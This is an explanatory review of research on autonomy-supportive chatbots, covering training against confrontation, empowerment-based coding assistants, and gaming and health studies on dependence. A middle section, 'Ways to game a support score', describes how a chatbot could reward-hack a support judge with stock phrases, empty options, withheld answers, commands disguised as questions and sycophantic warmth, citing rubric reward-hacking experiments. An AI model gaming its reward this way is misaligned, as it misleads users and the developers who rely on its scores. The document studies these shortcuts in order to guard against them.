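An LLM judge then compared each trained model's replies with those of the original model. It decided which reply did more to sustain the client's goal (goal persistence) and which did more to respect the client's autonomy (relational attunement). Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change from the original model.

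| Model | Method | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Penalize confrontation | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalize confrontation | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Penalize capitulation | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalize capitulation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize both | 0.42 | 0.58 |
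| Qwen3-8B | Imitate good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt only | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Penalizing confrontation reduced goal persistence in all nine training runs, across all three models. It improved attunement in Qwen3 and Llama but made no clear difference in Qwen2.5. The drop in goal persistence was larger when the researchers let the model move further from its original behavior. At the loosest setting, Qwen3's goal persistence fell to 0.26 and its attunement rose to 0.73.

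One pair of replies shows the trained model failing to challenge a client where the original did. The client said that they drank five or six beers, but spread over a whole evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained version said, "That's a good point", and did not pursue the matter. Across all the model's test replies, directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%.

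Penalizing capitulation had little effect, probably because the models rarely capitulated. Only 3% to 9% of their sampled replies were capitulations, while 24% to 60% were confrontational. Qwen2.5 also had only 20 capitulation pairs and Llama only 47, so the training had little chance to work on those models.

Chen, Shen and Tang also found that the bad examples have to come from the model being trained. When another model had written all the failed replies, Qwen3 learned to tell good replies from bad ones about 80% of the time but kept writing the same replies as before. A developer who wants a chatbot to be less controlling should collect examples of subtle pressure from its own replies. The reply that told the accounts worker to resign this week would teach little to a chatbot that never writes anything so blunt.

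The prompt looks like the best option in the table. It told Qwen3 to reflect the client's position, respect their autonomy without arguing, and keep the direction of the session open. Attunement rose to 0.81, and the small drop in goal persistence could have been due to chance. Chen, Shen and Tang conclude that the loss of persistence comes from the optimization rather than from attunement itself.

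That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the prompt's goal persistence is 0.37 to 0.53, which includes the 0.40 that came from penalizing confrontation. The researchers tested the prompt on only one model. The prompt also asked for both qualities at once, so it is fairer to compare it with the training that penalized both failures, and those two differ in goal persistence by only 0.03. The prompt's advantage in attunement is much clearer.

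Lower goal persistence isn't always bad for autonomy. Chen, Shen and Tang point out that persistence is legitimate here because the client chose the goal. The accounts worker has not chosen a goal, so a chatbot that stopped pressing them to resign would have improved. The reply about the beers is worse for any user, because the chatbot agreed with a doubtful claim to avoid friction.

The researchers had trouble measuring goal persistence. Two LLM judges at first agreed poorly about whether a reply kept the client's goal alive, with a kappa of 0.33. When the researchers required a judge to quote the words that did so, kappa rose to 0.60. The two figures come from different sets of replies, but the second set wasn't simply easier to score, since agreement about attunement, where the instructions stayed the same, fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

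Three people with counselling training agreed much less, with an average weighted kappa between pairs of 0.13 for goal persistence and 0.42 for attunement. Two agreed fairly well about persistence, at 0.65, while the third gave high marks to replies that pushed the client. When the three compared replies side by side, their majority choice matched the judge's in 76% of decided cases for persistence and 71% for attunement. The direction of the main result is therefore fairly credible, but the model's "persistence" depends partly on how one judge understood the word.

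### Training for empowerment

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes a way to train a programming assistant without ratings or judges. The assistant learns to complete the obvious parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

They define empowerment as the influence of a person's next action on what happens later. Mathematically, it is the mutual information between the person's next piece of text, a, and the future text, f, given the text so far, s. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing from knowing another. You learn almost nothing new about a finished program from knowing that the programmer is about to type a closing bracket, but you learn a lot from knowing which of two algorithms they will pick.

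This quantity is hard to calculate, so the researchers use an upper limit:

I(a; f | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | f, s) ≤ H(a | s).

H(a | s) is the entropy of the next text, or how unpredictable it is. Predictable text can't have much influence, so the assistant may as well write it. To build the training data, the researchers cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of what came next. They kept the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

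By this definition, text must be unpredictable to have much influence, but unpredictable text may still have little. For example, the names a programmer gives to variables are hard to predict but rarely matter.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* used training data from 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with one attempted solution. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions, although the paper's ICML abstract describes the method as learning from text written by humans. The same model then played the programmer in a test on 554 new problems. It solved more than twice as many with a Llama assistant trained using the method as with the best alternative. The method also outperformed the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

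Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they preferred the empowerment assistant. The published p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. People accepted 8.1% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Its suggestions were still almost twice as long on average (82 characters against 44), and it made more of them (about 333 per person against 208). People may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. By the paper's formula, text needed a probability of about 80% to count as obvious in the simulation, but only about 6% in the version that people used.

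Nobody asked these programmers whether they felt they were acting willingly, and empowerment in this sense can differ from felt autonomy. An employee whose manager orders them to choose a new supplier by noon has a lot of influence over what happens next but may feel pushed around. A tourist who happily follows a guide through an old town can be fully autonomous with almost no influence over the route. Sharma and colleagues use a third concept, since their definition of empowerment includes having accurate beliefs.

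Predictable words can also matter a great deal to the person who says them, as "I do" does at a wedding. If the accounts worker begins a letter to their manager with "I am writing to", a model may well predict a resignation, and an assistant that completes the sentence that way has suggested resigning. Even in programming, routine code that bores an expert may be what a beginner needs to practise.

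The method still avoids directly rewarding flattery, because it doesn't use approval as a training signal. It also teaches the assistant when to stop, like the teachers in the puzzle study who left the cube in the student's hands.

### Ways to game a support score

A chatbot trained to raise a support score may learn to do so without making users more autonomous, which would be a form of social reward hacking. Researchers have seen some of the likely shortcuts in other kinds of training, but others are only predictions.

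| Shortcut | Status |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases such as "it's up to you" | Observed for other phrases when researchers rigged the judge; predicted for phrases about choice |
| Empty options | Predicted |
| Withheld answers | Predicted as a way to raise support scores; possible excess observed in one tutor |
| Answers disguised as questions | Observed in tutors |
| Warmth that scores as relatedness | Harm to accuracy observed; effect on relatedness scores predicted |

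In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a bonus whenever its reply contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, or praise for its own answer. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to include the feature to get the bonus, while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of health questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

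The model learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good replies. Good advice often includes a reminder that the decision is the user's, so a chatbot would probably learn early to add a stock phrase saying so. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence might not help, because the judge could easily quote that phrase.

A chatbot could learn to offer empty options if the judge scoring its replies checks only part of a criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and looked for cases where a reply received credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In about a third of these cases, the criterion asked for two things and the reply provided only one. A judge applying the criterion "offers a choice and includes a way to stay in the job"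 could make the same mistake and give full marks to a reply that offers three ways of resigning. Mahmoud and colleagues did not look for empty options, so this is a prediction.

Using a stronger judge reduces undeserved credit. When GPT-4o-mini scored the medical replies, the share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

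However, even a good judge can apply bad criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports, from the same study, that judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight was on things that a reply should contain, and the trained model's replies had become more complete but less concise and less accurate. A list of supportive behaviors has the same weakness. Someone who wants a one-sentence answer about whether to repair a car could get sympathy, a question about their values, and four options with a reason for each.

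Withholding an answer can look like respect for a user's initiative. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' comparison, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away the answer in 0.9% of lessons, but its students improved by just 4.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that it may withhold too much, though this doesn't show that it learned to do so to raise a score. When the penalty was low, some of their own tutors instead avoided stating an answer by asking a question that left almost nothing to work out, such as "2+3=?". A chatbot could similarly turn "resign this week" into "Have you thought about resigning this week?", and a judge that looked only for commands would miss it.

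Warmth is a risk if the reward covers relatedness as well as autonomy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. The instructions for making replies warmer were to reassure users, validate their feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every fact the same. Reassurance, validation and a friendly tone would probably raise a relatedness score. Rewarding that score without also checking accuracy could make the chatbot more pleasant but less truthful, and the score would not show the decline.

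Changing the criteria during training makes them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some of the criteria at random at each step, so the model can't rely on the same few easy points. On medical and scientific questions outside the training data, this raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. The method works best when 30% to 50% of the criteria are removed. These gains are modest, and dropping criteria can't fix a list that leaves out something important. Developers can look for such gaps by asking people who haven't seen the criteria to compare the trained chatbot's replies with the original's.

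## Can a chatbot that meets people's needs make them more dependent?

People tend to go back to whatever makes them feel free, capable and cared for. A chatbot that did this very well might be hard to stop using, in which case training it to support these needs would cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Psychologists have studied the same problem in video games, which can also meet all three needs and which some players struggle to stop playing. Their results suggest that what is missing from the rest of a player's life matters at least as much as how satisfying the game is.

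### Compensation and need density

One explanation is that people whose needs go unmet elsewhere use a product to compensate. A shop assistant whose manager criticizes everything may play a game every evening because it is the only place where they succeed. *The Effects of Need Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction on Flourishing* describes research by Sheldon and Gunz in which unmet needs made people want the missing experience. Having plenty of that experience did not reduce the desire for it, so users may keep returning even after a product meets their needs.

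The other explanation is need density, a property of the product itself. A game can offer choices, adjust its difficulty to the player and connect them with other people, all within minutes. Few schools or jobs can match that. Chatbots may have an even higher need density. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that AI companions are available at all hours for little or no money, and that users don't have to worry about annoying them.

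Scott Rigby and Richard Ryan combined the two ideas in 2011 in what they called the need density hypothesis. It predicts the most problematic gaming among people who get a lot of need satisfaction from games and little from the rest of their lives. A simple equation helps to keep the ideas apart:

dependence = a × frustration in life + b × satisfaction from the product + c × (frustration × satisfaction)

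Each term makes a different prediction about a need-supportive chatbot:

- If only a is positive (pure compensation), making the chatbot more satisfying does no harm. It reduces dependence if it also makes the user's life outside the chat less frustrating.
- If b is positive (pure density), every gain in satisfaction from the chatbot adds some dependence, even among users who are happy with the rest of their lives.
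- If c is positive (the combined hypothesis), the same gain adds the most dependence among people whose needs go unmet elsewhere, who may also need the support most.

### Evidence from video games and internet use

Some early results favored the combined hypothesis. Allen and Anderson (2018), in *Satisfaction and frustration of basic psychological needs*, tested it on undergraduates and found that those whose needs were met only in games had the highest risk of problematic gaming.

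Mills, Milyavskaya and colleagues, in *Exploring the pull and push underlying problem video game use*, measured frustration in daily life and satisfaction in games separately. They surveyed 922 adults with an average age of 23.5. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when a predictor differs by one:

| Predictor | Hours spent gaming | Problem gaming |
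|---|---|---|
| Need satisfaction in games | 0.350 | 0.257 |
| Need frustration in daily life | 0.102 | 0.332 |
| Satisfaction × frustration | 0.087 | 0.075 |

The coefficients for satisfaction in games, frustration in life and their interaction were all positive, though the interaction was small. Satisfaction in games predicted how much people played better than frustration in life did. Frustration had the larger coefficient for problem gaming, but the difference could be due to chance. Satisfaction also predicted problem gaming among people with little frustration, which is consistent with a pure density explanation.

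If these figures were causal and applied to chatbots, a chatbot that raised satisfaction by one standard deviation would raise dependence by 0.257. To offset that, it would have to lower frustration in the user's life by about 0.77 standard deviations (0.257 / 0.332, ignoring the small interaction), which is a lot for a chatbot to achieve.

However, the density effect may be smaller than it looks. One item on the problem gaming scale measures whether people often think about games between sessions, which a contented enthusiast would also do. Mills and colleagues suggest that enthusiasm may explain the link with satisfaction.

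*Are Video Games and School Conflictual or Complementary Contexts* (2024) surveyed 309 Belgian adolescents who played every day, about 95% of them boys. It concluded that the results support need density, because problem gaming was higher when satisfaction in games exceeded satisfaction at school. But the coefficients support compensation better. Satisfaction at school had a coefficient of −0.19, and satisfaction in games had −0.01. The test for a mismatch subtracts the game coefficient from the school one, which gives −0.18, so the result is significant because of school alone. The interaction was also −0.01, so students who were dissatisfied with school reported about as much problem gaming whether or not they found games very satisfying.

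The simple correlations show the same pattern. Problem gaming correlated at 0.45 with need frustration at school and at −0.05 with need satisfaction in games. The adolescents didn't find games significantly more satisfying than school. But everyone in the sample played daily, so the study can't show what draws people into gaming.

The Belgian researchers cite two other studies that tested for the interaction and also did not find it, one of 14- and 15-year-olds by Przybylski and Weinstein and one of undergraduates by Bender and Gentile. According to *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, Bender and Gentile think satisfaction in games may be a risk factor and satisfaction in life may be a protective one, with the two working somewhat independently.

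Frustrated needs could also lead to problem gaming even when the game doesn't make up for them. *Basic psychological needs in gambling and gaming problems* suggests that frustration may do this partly by lowering self-control and self-esteem and increasing depressive symptoms. The shop assistant may keep playing because they are too worn out to stop, even if the game no longer makes them feel capable.

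All these studies surveyed people once. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017), in *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics*, twice surveyed 2,316 American adults who played online games, six months apart. Higher need satisfaction in life predicted slightly fewer symptoms of gaming disorder later (−0.08), after allowing for the symptoms people already had. Symptoms also predicted slightly lower need satisfaction later (−0.06), so low need satisfaction and gaming symptoms may each worsen the other. In a separate analysis, people one standard deviation higher in need satisfaction had about 18% fewer symptoms six months later. The average player had half a symptom out of a possible nine, so the difference was less than a tenth of a symptom.

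Very few players met the full criteria for a disorder at the start, and none of them still did at the end. Problem gaming may therefore come and go, at least among adults with an average age of 49. The survey didn't ask about need satisfaction in games, so it doesn't test density. Weinstein and colleagues also cite studies that found people with less need satisfaction used Facebook and the internet more excessively, but those studies were cross-sectional.

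The best evidence against the idea that dense need satisfaction alone makes people dependent comes from gaming logs. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) matched about 11,000 daily surveys from 555 American players with their logs, and also analyzed 102,000 sessions by about 9,000 players of the game *PowerWash Simulator*. Need satisfaction was weakly related, or unrelated, to whether people played again soon, how long they played and how quickly they came back. Earlier studies relied on people's own reports of both their needs and their gaming, so some of the correlations they found may reflect how people answer questionnaires. But the logs cover short-term play, and someone can become dependent on a game without playing it for longer after a satisfying session.

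The gaming research supports a link between unmet needs in life and problematic use, although the one study that followed players over time found the link to be small. The evidence that products that meet people's needs make them dependent is weaker and more mixed. Chatbots could still have different effects because, unlike games, they can remember what users tell them about their personal lives.

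### Surveys and accounts from chatbot users

Zhong, Luo and Lyu (2024), in *How Do Personal Attributes Shape AI Dependency in Chinese Higher Education Context?*, surveyed 958 university students who had used ChatGPT for academic work. They measured need frustration with the 12 frustration items of the BPNSFS. Their six-item dependency scale included failed attempts to use ChatGPT less for assignments, so it covered loss of control as well as heavy use.

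Need frustration had a direct link of 0.136 with dependency. Students whose needs were more frustrated also expected more of ChatGPT, and students who expected more were more dependent on it. This indirect route adds about 0.08 (0.331 × 0.242), and two smaller routes through negative emotions bring the total to about 0.25. The whole model, which also included personality traits, explained 12.3% of the variation in dependency. How often students used ChatGPT did not significantly predict dependency.

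Zhong and colleagues interpret the link as compensation, since ChatGPT's immediate answers could give struggling students a sense of competence and control. But they did not ask whether ChatGPT satisfied the students' needs, so they can't distinguish students who found it deeply satisfying from students who were just desperate to finish their assignments.

It also can't show which came first. Frustration may lead students to depend on ChatGPT, but depending on it may also make students feel incompetent, or something else may cause both. If falling behind with coursework correlated at 0.5 with frustration and at 0.5 with dependency, it would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between them, even if neither affected the other. Arrows in a statistical model don't solve this, because the researchers choose their direction. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the direction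 of the effect. Surveying the same students repeatedly would help, but randomized trials would help more.

The young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues often described the reverse, with chatbot use coming first and frustration following. One wrote that they "almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", although they knew they could learn new things without one. Some answers also fit the density explanation. Only one of 15 design features, the chatbot's validation of users' thoughts and feelings, clearly separated self-described dependent users from the rest. The dependent users said it had somewhat increased their use. But people aren't always right about why they do things, and the researchers couldn't ask follow-up questions because they used an online questionnaire.

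Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analyzed 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments from forums about AI companions, mental health, religion and technology in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*. Compensation and density often appear in the same post, with something missing from the person's life and a chatbot that is unusually good at providing it. For example, one person who worked odd hours and usually came home to nobody began to look forward to getting home to chat with an AI character. Another did not want to burden friends and trusted AI more than some of them.

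These posts show how dependence can feel, but not how common it is. People with strong feelings about AI companions are more likely to post about them, and someone who lost interest in a chatbot after a month probably won't. Huang and colleagues also paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy, so the published quotations are not the users' exact words.

### Relatedness: warmth or human ties?

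A chatbot could support relatedness by being warm itself or by helping users with their human relationships. Suppose the person who works odd hours writes at midnight that they just got home. A chatbot aiming for warmth might reply, "I've been waiting to hear about your day!" One aiming to help with the user's human relationships might say, "That sounds like a long shift. Do you have a day off this week when one of your friends is free?"

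In the equation, warmth mostly raises satisfaction from the product, while better human relationships lower frustration in life. Warmth makes the chatbot harder to leave if density is right, and if compensation is right it is harmless but leaves the cause of the dependence in place. Helping users with their human relationships should reduce dependence in either case, so it is the safer aim for a developer who doesn't know which explanation is right. It also fits Ryan and Deci's definition of relatedness better, because people need to care for others as well as receive care, and a chatbot has no troubles that the user could help with.

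But a chatbot that only redirects people can do harm too. One depressed Reddit user found it comforting to cry to an AI character until it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. The user who feared burdening friends might also feel rejected if a chatbot kept telling them to call someone, and some people have nobody to call.

The chatbot should therefore be warm without making its own relationship with the user the goal. It can listen well without saying that it missed them. It can help someone write to an old friend or rehearse a conversation they dread. One Reddit commenter recommended that people with social anxiety practice with chatbots, although Reddit posts can't show whether the practice carries over to conversations with people. If the user doesn't want to talk about friends, the chatbot should drop the subject, because pressing it would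 frustrate their autonomy.

A developer who wants to reward a chatbot for supporting users' relationships with other people would have to look for effects outside the chat. Users who score high on feeling close to the chatbot may be less lonely, or they may have stopped seeing people.

### Competence: does doing the task help?

Competence includes both being effective and growing in ability, and a chatbot that does someone's work can make them more effective while hindering their growth. Some of Milton and colleagues' participants reported better grades since handing their schoolwork to a chatbot, but one of them also reported learning less.

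Whether relying on a chatbot is a problem depends on what the person wants to be good at. A baker who has a chatbot write the shop's allergen labels loses no skill they care about and gets more time for baking, which supports their competence. An apprentice who has it work out the quantities for every batch misses practice they need to become competent, and may be stuck when the internet is down.

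The apprentice's dependence could also reinforce itself, because less practice means less skill, which makes the next batch harder to attempt alone. Someone who already feels incompetent has the most reason to hand over the work, and so may be the first to become dependent in this way. This would fit Zhong and colleagues' results, but so would several other explanations.

People may become dependent on a chatbot even if they want to learn. In Milton and colleagues' survey, users who described themselves as dependent agreed more strongly than other users that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. They may have been learning some things while losing others, or mistaken better results for better skills. A chatbot could help by letting users do the step they want to learn and doing the rest itself.

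### Autonomy: can good questions become a crutch?

Autonomy support seems the least likely of the three kinds of support to make people dependent, because a helper who respects someone's initiative also respects their decision to leave. One Reddit user became so absorbed in chatting for a few days that it affected their work. They began telling their favorite character when they had to get back to work, and it became a kind of accountability partner. But the user had to ask for this, and someone more absorbed or less aware of the problem might never have done so.

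Autonomy support can attract people who don't get it elsewhere. For someone with a domineering family, a chatbot may be the only one that asks what they want. Being asked could give them the confidence to make a decision their family dislikes, or it could make conversations with their family feel worse by comparison.

A person could also come to depend on a chatbot's questions. Suppose a chatbot helps someone think through a job offer by asking what matters to them, and then does the same for a holiday, a haircut and a text to their sister. Every reply might get full marks for autonomy support while the person gradually loses confidence in decisions they haven't talked through. A judge that scores one reply at a time would miss this. One possible remedy is for the chatbot to point out when the user has already made up their mind.

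### When users endorse their dependence

In one of the Reddit posts, a person described relying heavily on AI characters to cope with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation, even though they were also in therapy. They said they depended on the AI and hoped it would never change. Another person, a Christian, worried that they were starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God, and asked whether it was right to keep depending on it.

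Self-determination theory treats these cases differently. The person in therapy endorses their reliance, so they seem autonomously dependent, like the couples in Ryan and Deci's encyclopedia entry. The Christian feels conflicted about theirs, which suggests some autonomy frustration, even if ChatGPT is a much smaller part of their life.

Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues (2009) drew a similar distinction for games in *Having to versus wanting to play*. They predicted that people whose needs are satisfied would feel that they want to play, while people with unmet needs would be more likely to feel that they have to. A developer could ask users whether they want to use the chatbot or feel that they have to. Their answers would separate willing reliance from compulsion better than hours of use would, although someone whose preferences the chatbot has shaped could sincerely answer "want".

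Under the theory, endorsed reliance can still be harmful if it damages competence or relatedness. If the person in therapy stopped seeing friends, or could no longer calm down without the AI, their endorsement would not make up for the loss. It is much harder to say what is wrong when someone endorses the reliance and also feels capable and cared for.

A self-determination theorist might answer that a chatbot can't meet the need for relatedness, whatever the user feels, because it can't really care about anyone. But researchers usually measure whether needs are met by asking people how they feel, and it would be arbitrary to reject the answers only when they favor a chatbot. Ryan and Deci's comparison of needs to vitamins suggests a better test, because a deficiency eventually shows even in people who feel fine at first. If a chatbot can't meet the need for relatedness, its contented users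 should eventually become more depressed or do worse in some other measurable way. If they don't, the theory gives no good reason to call their reliance harmful.

Heavy reliance on an AI is also a concern for a reason that doesn't depend on the theory. The company that runs the AI could change it or shut it down, and the person in therapy would lose something they rely on heavily. This is a risk rather than a present harm, and people who rely on a single friend face a similar one, but losing a friend doesn't usually affect thousands of people at once, as shutting down an AI could.

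### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory can say that the objection confuses satisfying someone during a chat with supporting their needs. Rigby and Ryan's *Time Well Spent* (2017) distinguishes the satisfactions that lead people to choose a form of entertainment from its contribution to happiness and a good life. Peters and colleagues' model similarly distinguishes the task sphere from the life sphere. If a companion chatbot feels wonderful to use but leaves someone with fewer friends, it has frustrated their need for relatedness in the life sphere, so defenders would not call it need-supportive.

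They can also point to gaming research, cited by Ballou and colleagues, that associates need satisfaction during play with better mental health during and after it. If frustration elsewhere in someone's life causes the trouble, making a product less satisfying would take away their relief without fixing the frustration. Mills and colleagues similarly argue that trying to satisfy one's needs is healthy, even when gaming has become a problem. They recommend helping people gradually change how they play and find other activities that fit their values, rather than "cutting the cord".

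This is a good reply to the claim that need support must cause dependence. It is less reassuring about what companies will build, because satisfaction during a chat is much easier to measure and sell than a better life outside it. A chatbot trained on in-chat scores could become the dense, hard-to-leave product that the objection describes, even if its developer sincerely believed it supported users' needs.

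The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute, because any chatbot that makes people dependent could be declared not truly need-supportive after the fact. To avoid this, defenders would have to name the supportive behaviors in advance, such as helping a user write to an old friend or leaving an apprentice to do the step they want to learn. If people who received that support still became harmfully dependent, defenders would have to accept it as evidence against the target.

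## Does autonomy-supportive help lower harmful dependence?

For autonomy-supportive chatbots to leave fewer users harmfully dependent, several effects have to follow one another:

trained conduct → perceived support → need satisfaction → lower dependence

For autonomy-support training to lower harmful dependence, it has to change how the chatbot talks, and users have to feel more supported as a result. That feeling has to satisfy more of their psychological needs, which in turn has to make them less likely to rely on the chatbot in harmful ways. Researchers have often tested the steps up to need satisfaction with teachers and health workers, but they have rarely tested the last step. No published trial appears to have followed the whole chain with a chatbot.

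### Trials with teachers

Reeve and Cheon's review of 51 programs is good evidence that helpers can learn to be more autonomy-supportive and that the people they help notice. In 37 of the 38 programs they class as experimental, researchers asked students whether their teachers had become more supportive, and students reported a significant improvement in 35. Observers rated lessons in 21 programs and saw an improvement in all of them. However, these results are less independent than they look, because Cheon co-wrote at least 15 of the 38 studies. Cheon's studies were mostly of physical education teachers in Korea.

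The review reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. For students' ratings of autonomy support, d ranged from 0.15 to 2.92. Reeve and Cheon call the effects large, but they count any d above 0.50 as large, while the usual threshold is 0.80.

Observers consistently saw bigger changes than students did. In one of the Korean trials, d was 2.26 for observers and 0.41 for students. Part of this gap arises because students with the same teacher often disagree, and a wider spread of ratings makes d smaller. Even so, a developer whose chatbot looks much more supportive in transcripts should expect users to feel a smaller change.

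Many of the programs also increased students' need satisfaction, and some improved their engagement, skills or grades. Reeve and Cheon don't list lower reliance on the teacher among the benefits. The closest benefits they list are that students became less passive and better at regulating their own learning, but a student can show initiative in class and still struggle without the teacher. Two research teams followed up after a year or more, but they checked whether the teachers were still autonomy-supportive with new classes, not how their former students were doing.

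One experiment, by Gurland and Evangelista, measured dependency. Children who had heard that their new teacher cared most about children's ideas also reported less dependency in their relationship with the teacher. But the experiment changed the children's expectations, not the teacher's training, and the children had only just met the teacher.

Reeve and Cheon also describe a pattern that is less encouraging for the hope that autonomy-supportive chatbots will lower harmful dependence. Autonomy support strongly predicts need satisfaction and good functioning but only weakly predicts less frustration and fewer problems, while controlling behavior strongly predicts frustration and problems. If harmful dependence follows the same pattern as these problems, developers may reduce it more by removing pressure than by adding choices and sympathy. The trials can't show which change matters more,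 because many of the programs taught teachers to make both.

### Health programs

Doctors and counsellors are a closer comparison than teachers in one way, because their patients eventually have to manage on their own. *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts* (Ng et al., 2012) combined 184 data sets, mostly from non-experimental studies. People who felt that a health worker supported their autonomy also reported greater satisfaction of their needs for autonomy (standardized coefficient 0.41), competence (0.33) and relatedness (0.47).

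Competence then mattered most for health. It had a direct link of 0.39 with psychological health, while autonomy was linked to it only through autonomous motivation. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives

- through competence: 0.33 × 0.39 ≈ 0.13
- through autonomy: 0.41 × 0.13 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003

If autonomy support affects dependence the way it affects psychological health, it would reduce dependence mainly by making people feel capable. That would be a problem for current chatbots, which are especially weak at helping people learn.

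Experiments are better evidence of cause. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 experiments with 30,088 participants. Deci and Ryan were co-authors. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d. Positive numbers favor the programs based on self-determination theory, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

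| Outcome | End of program | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived need support | 0.64* | 1.13 |
| Autonomy satisfaction | 0.37* | 0.25 |
| Competence satisfaction | 0.31* | 0.55 |
| Relatedness satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.30* | 0.18 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Health behavior, such as exercise | 0.45* | 0.28* |
| Psychological health | 0.29* | 0.14 |

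The effect on need satisfaction was smaller than the effect on perceived support, so the gains in perceived support apparently did not fully carry over to need satisfaction. Only six studies measured perceived support at follow-up, and they varied too much for the estimate of 1.13 to be reliable.

The most worrying result for dependence is that the health programs barely changed controlled motivation, such as feelings of guilt and pressure, though they gave people more reasons of their own to exercise or stop smoking. Feeling that one has to keep opening an app is also controlled motivation, so a supportive chatbot might likewise give people good reasons to use it without weakening the compulsion.

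The lasting effect on health behavior is more encouraging. At the final follow-ups, between one week and 30 months after the programs ended, people were still exercising more, or otherwise behaving more healthily, than those in the comparison groups. They would probably have stopped if they had only been trying to please a counsellor. This is some evidence that supportive help can leave people able to carry on alone, although it doesn't show how they felt about losing the help.

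*Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*, a meta-analysis limited to randomized trials, found a smaller effect on behavior, with an average d of 0.23 across 65 tests. Correcting for publication bias and small samples reduced it to about 0.15. People in these trials often know which group they are in, and only 26% of the studies Ntoumanis and colleagues reviewed prevented this. Someone who knows that a program is supposed to be supportive may rate it as supportive for that reason.

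These reviews give developers little help in choosing which behaviors to train. Ntoumanis and colleagues found that programs that offered choices or used non-controlling language did not satisfy needs significantly better than programs that didn't. They also describe an earlier review of 74 studies, in which Gillison and colleagues could not single out an effective technique either and concluded that several may have to be used together. There were few studies for comparisons like these, so some techniques may still matter more than others.

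### Help that teaches and help that fixes

The social psychologist Arie Nadler has studied reliance on helpers more directly. Komissarouk and Nadler (2014), in *"I" Seek Autonomy, "We" Rely on Each Other*, distinguish autonomy-oriented help-seeking, in which people ask how to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help-seeking, in which they ask the helper to solve it. *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* describes a questionnaire for measuring which kind people usually prefer and reports five studies that tested it across three cultural groups.

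Helpers also differ in which kind of help they give. For *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish*, researchers asked 50 American managers for examples from work and turned them into a 12-item questionnaire. Dependency help included answering a client on an employee's behalf, while autonomy help included letting the employee control the mouse as the manager explains where to click. Among 100 other workers, scores for the two kinds of help were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so a manager who often teaches may also often take over. A developer should therefore count both kinds in a chatbot's transcripts.

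What people want from help may affect whether it benefits them. *The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance* (2011) followed 110 new customer service employees. Asking for a lot of help was associated with better performance only among employees with certain motives, such as wanting to learn to manage alone. If this applies to chatbots, the same explanation could make one person more capable but not another. The study measured performance, though, so it doesn't show whether the other employees became dependent.

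Nadler's "autonomy" is closer to independence than to autonomy in self-determination theory. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet formula that keeps returning an error. The chatbot can either fix the formula or teach the user to fix it, and it can do either with or without pressure:

| | Fixes the formula | Teaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the user's wishes | "Here's the corrected version. I can explain it if you like." | "Since you want to learn this, try checking the brackets first." |
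| Pressures the user | "I've redone the whole sheet. You should leave formulas to me." | "You should know this by now. Try again before I help." |

Both replies in the top row support autonomy, but only the one on the right teaches anything. A user who always wants a quick fix could get replies like the one on the left for years, feel entirely free, and never learn to write a formula. Developers therefore have no reason to expect autonomy support alone to make users rely on the chatbot less.

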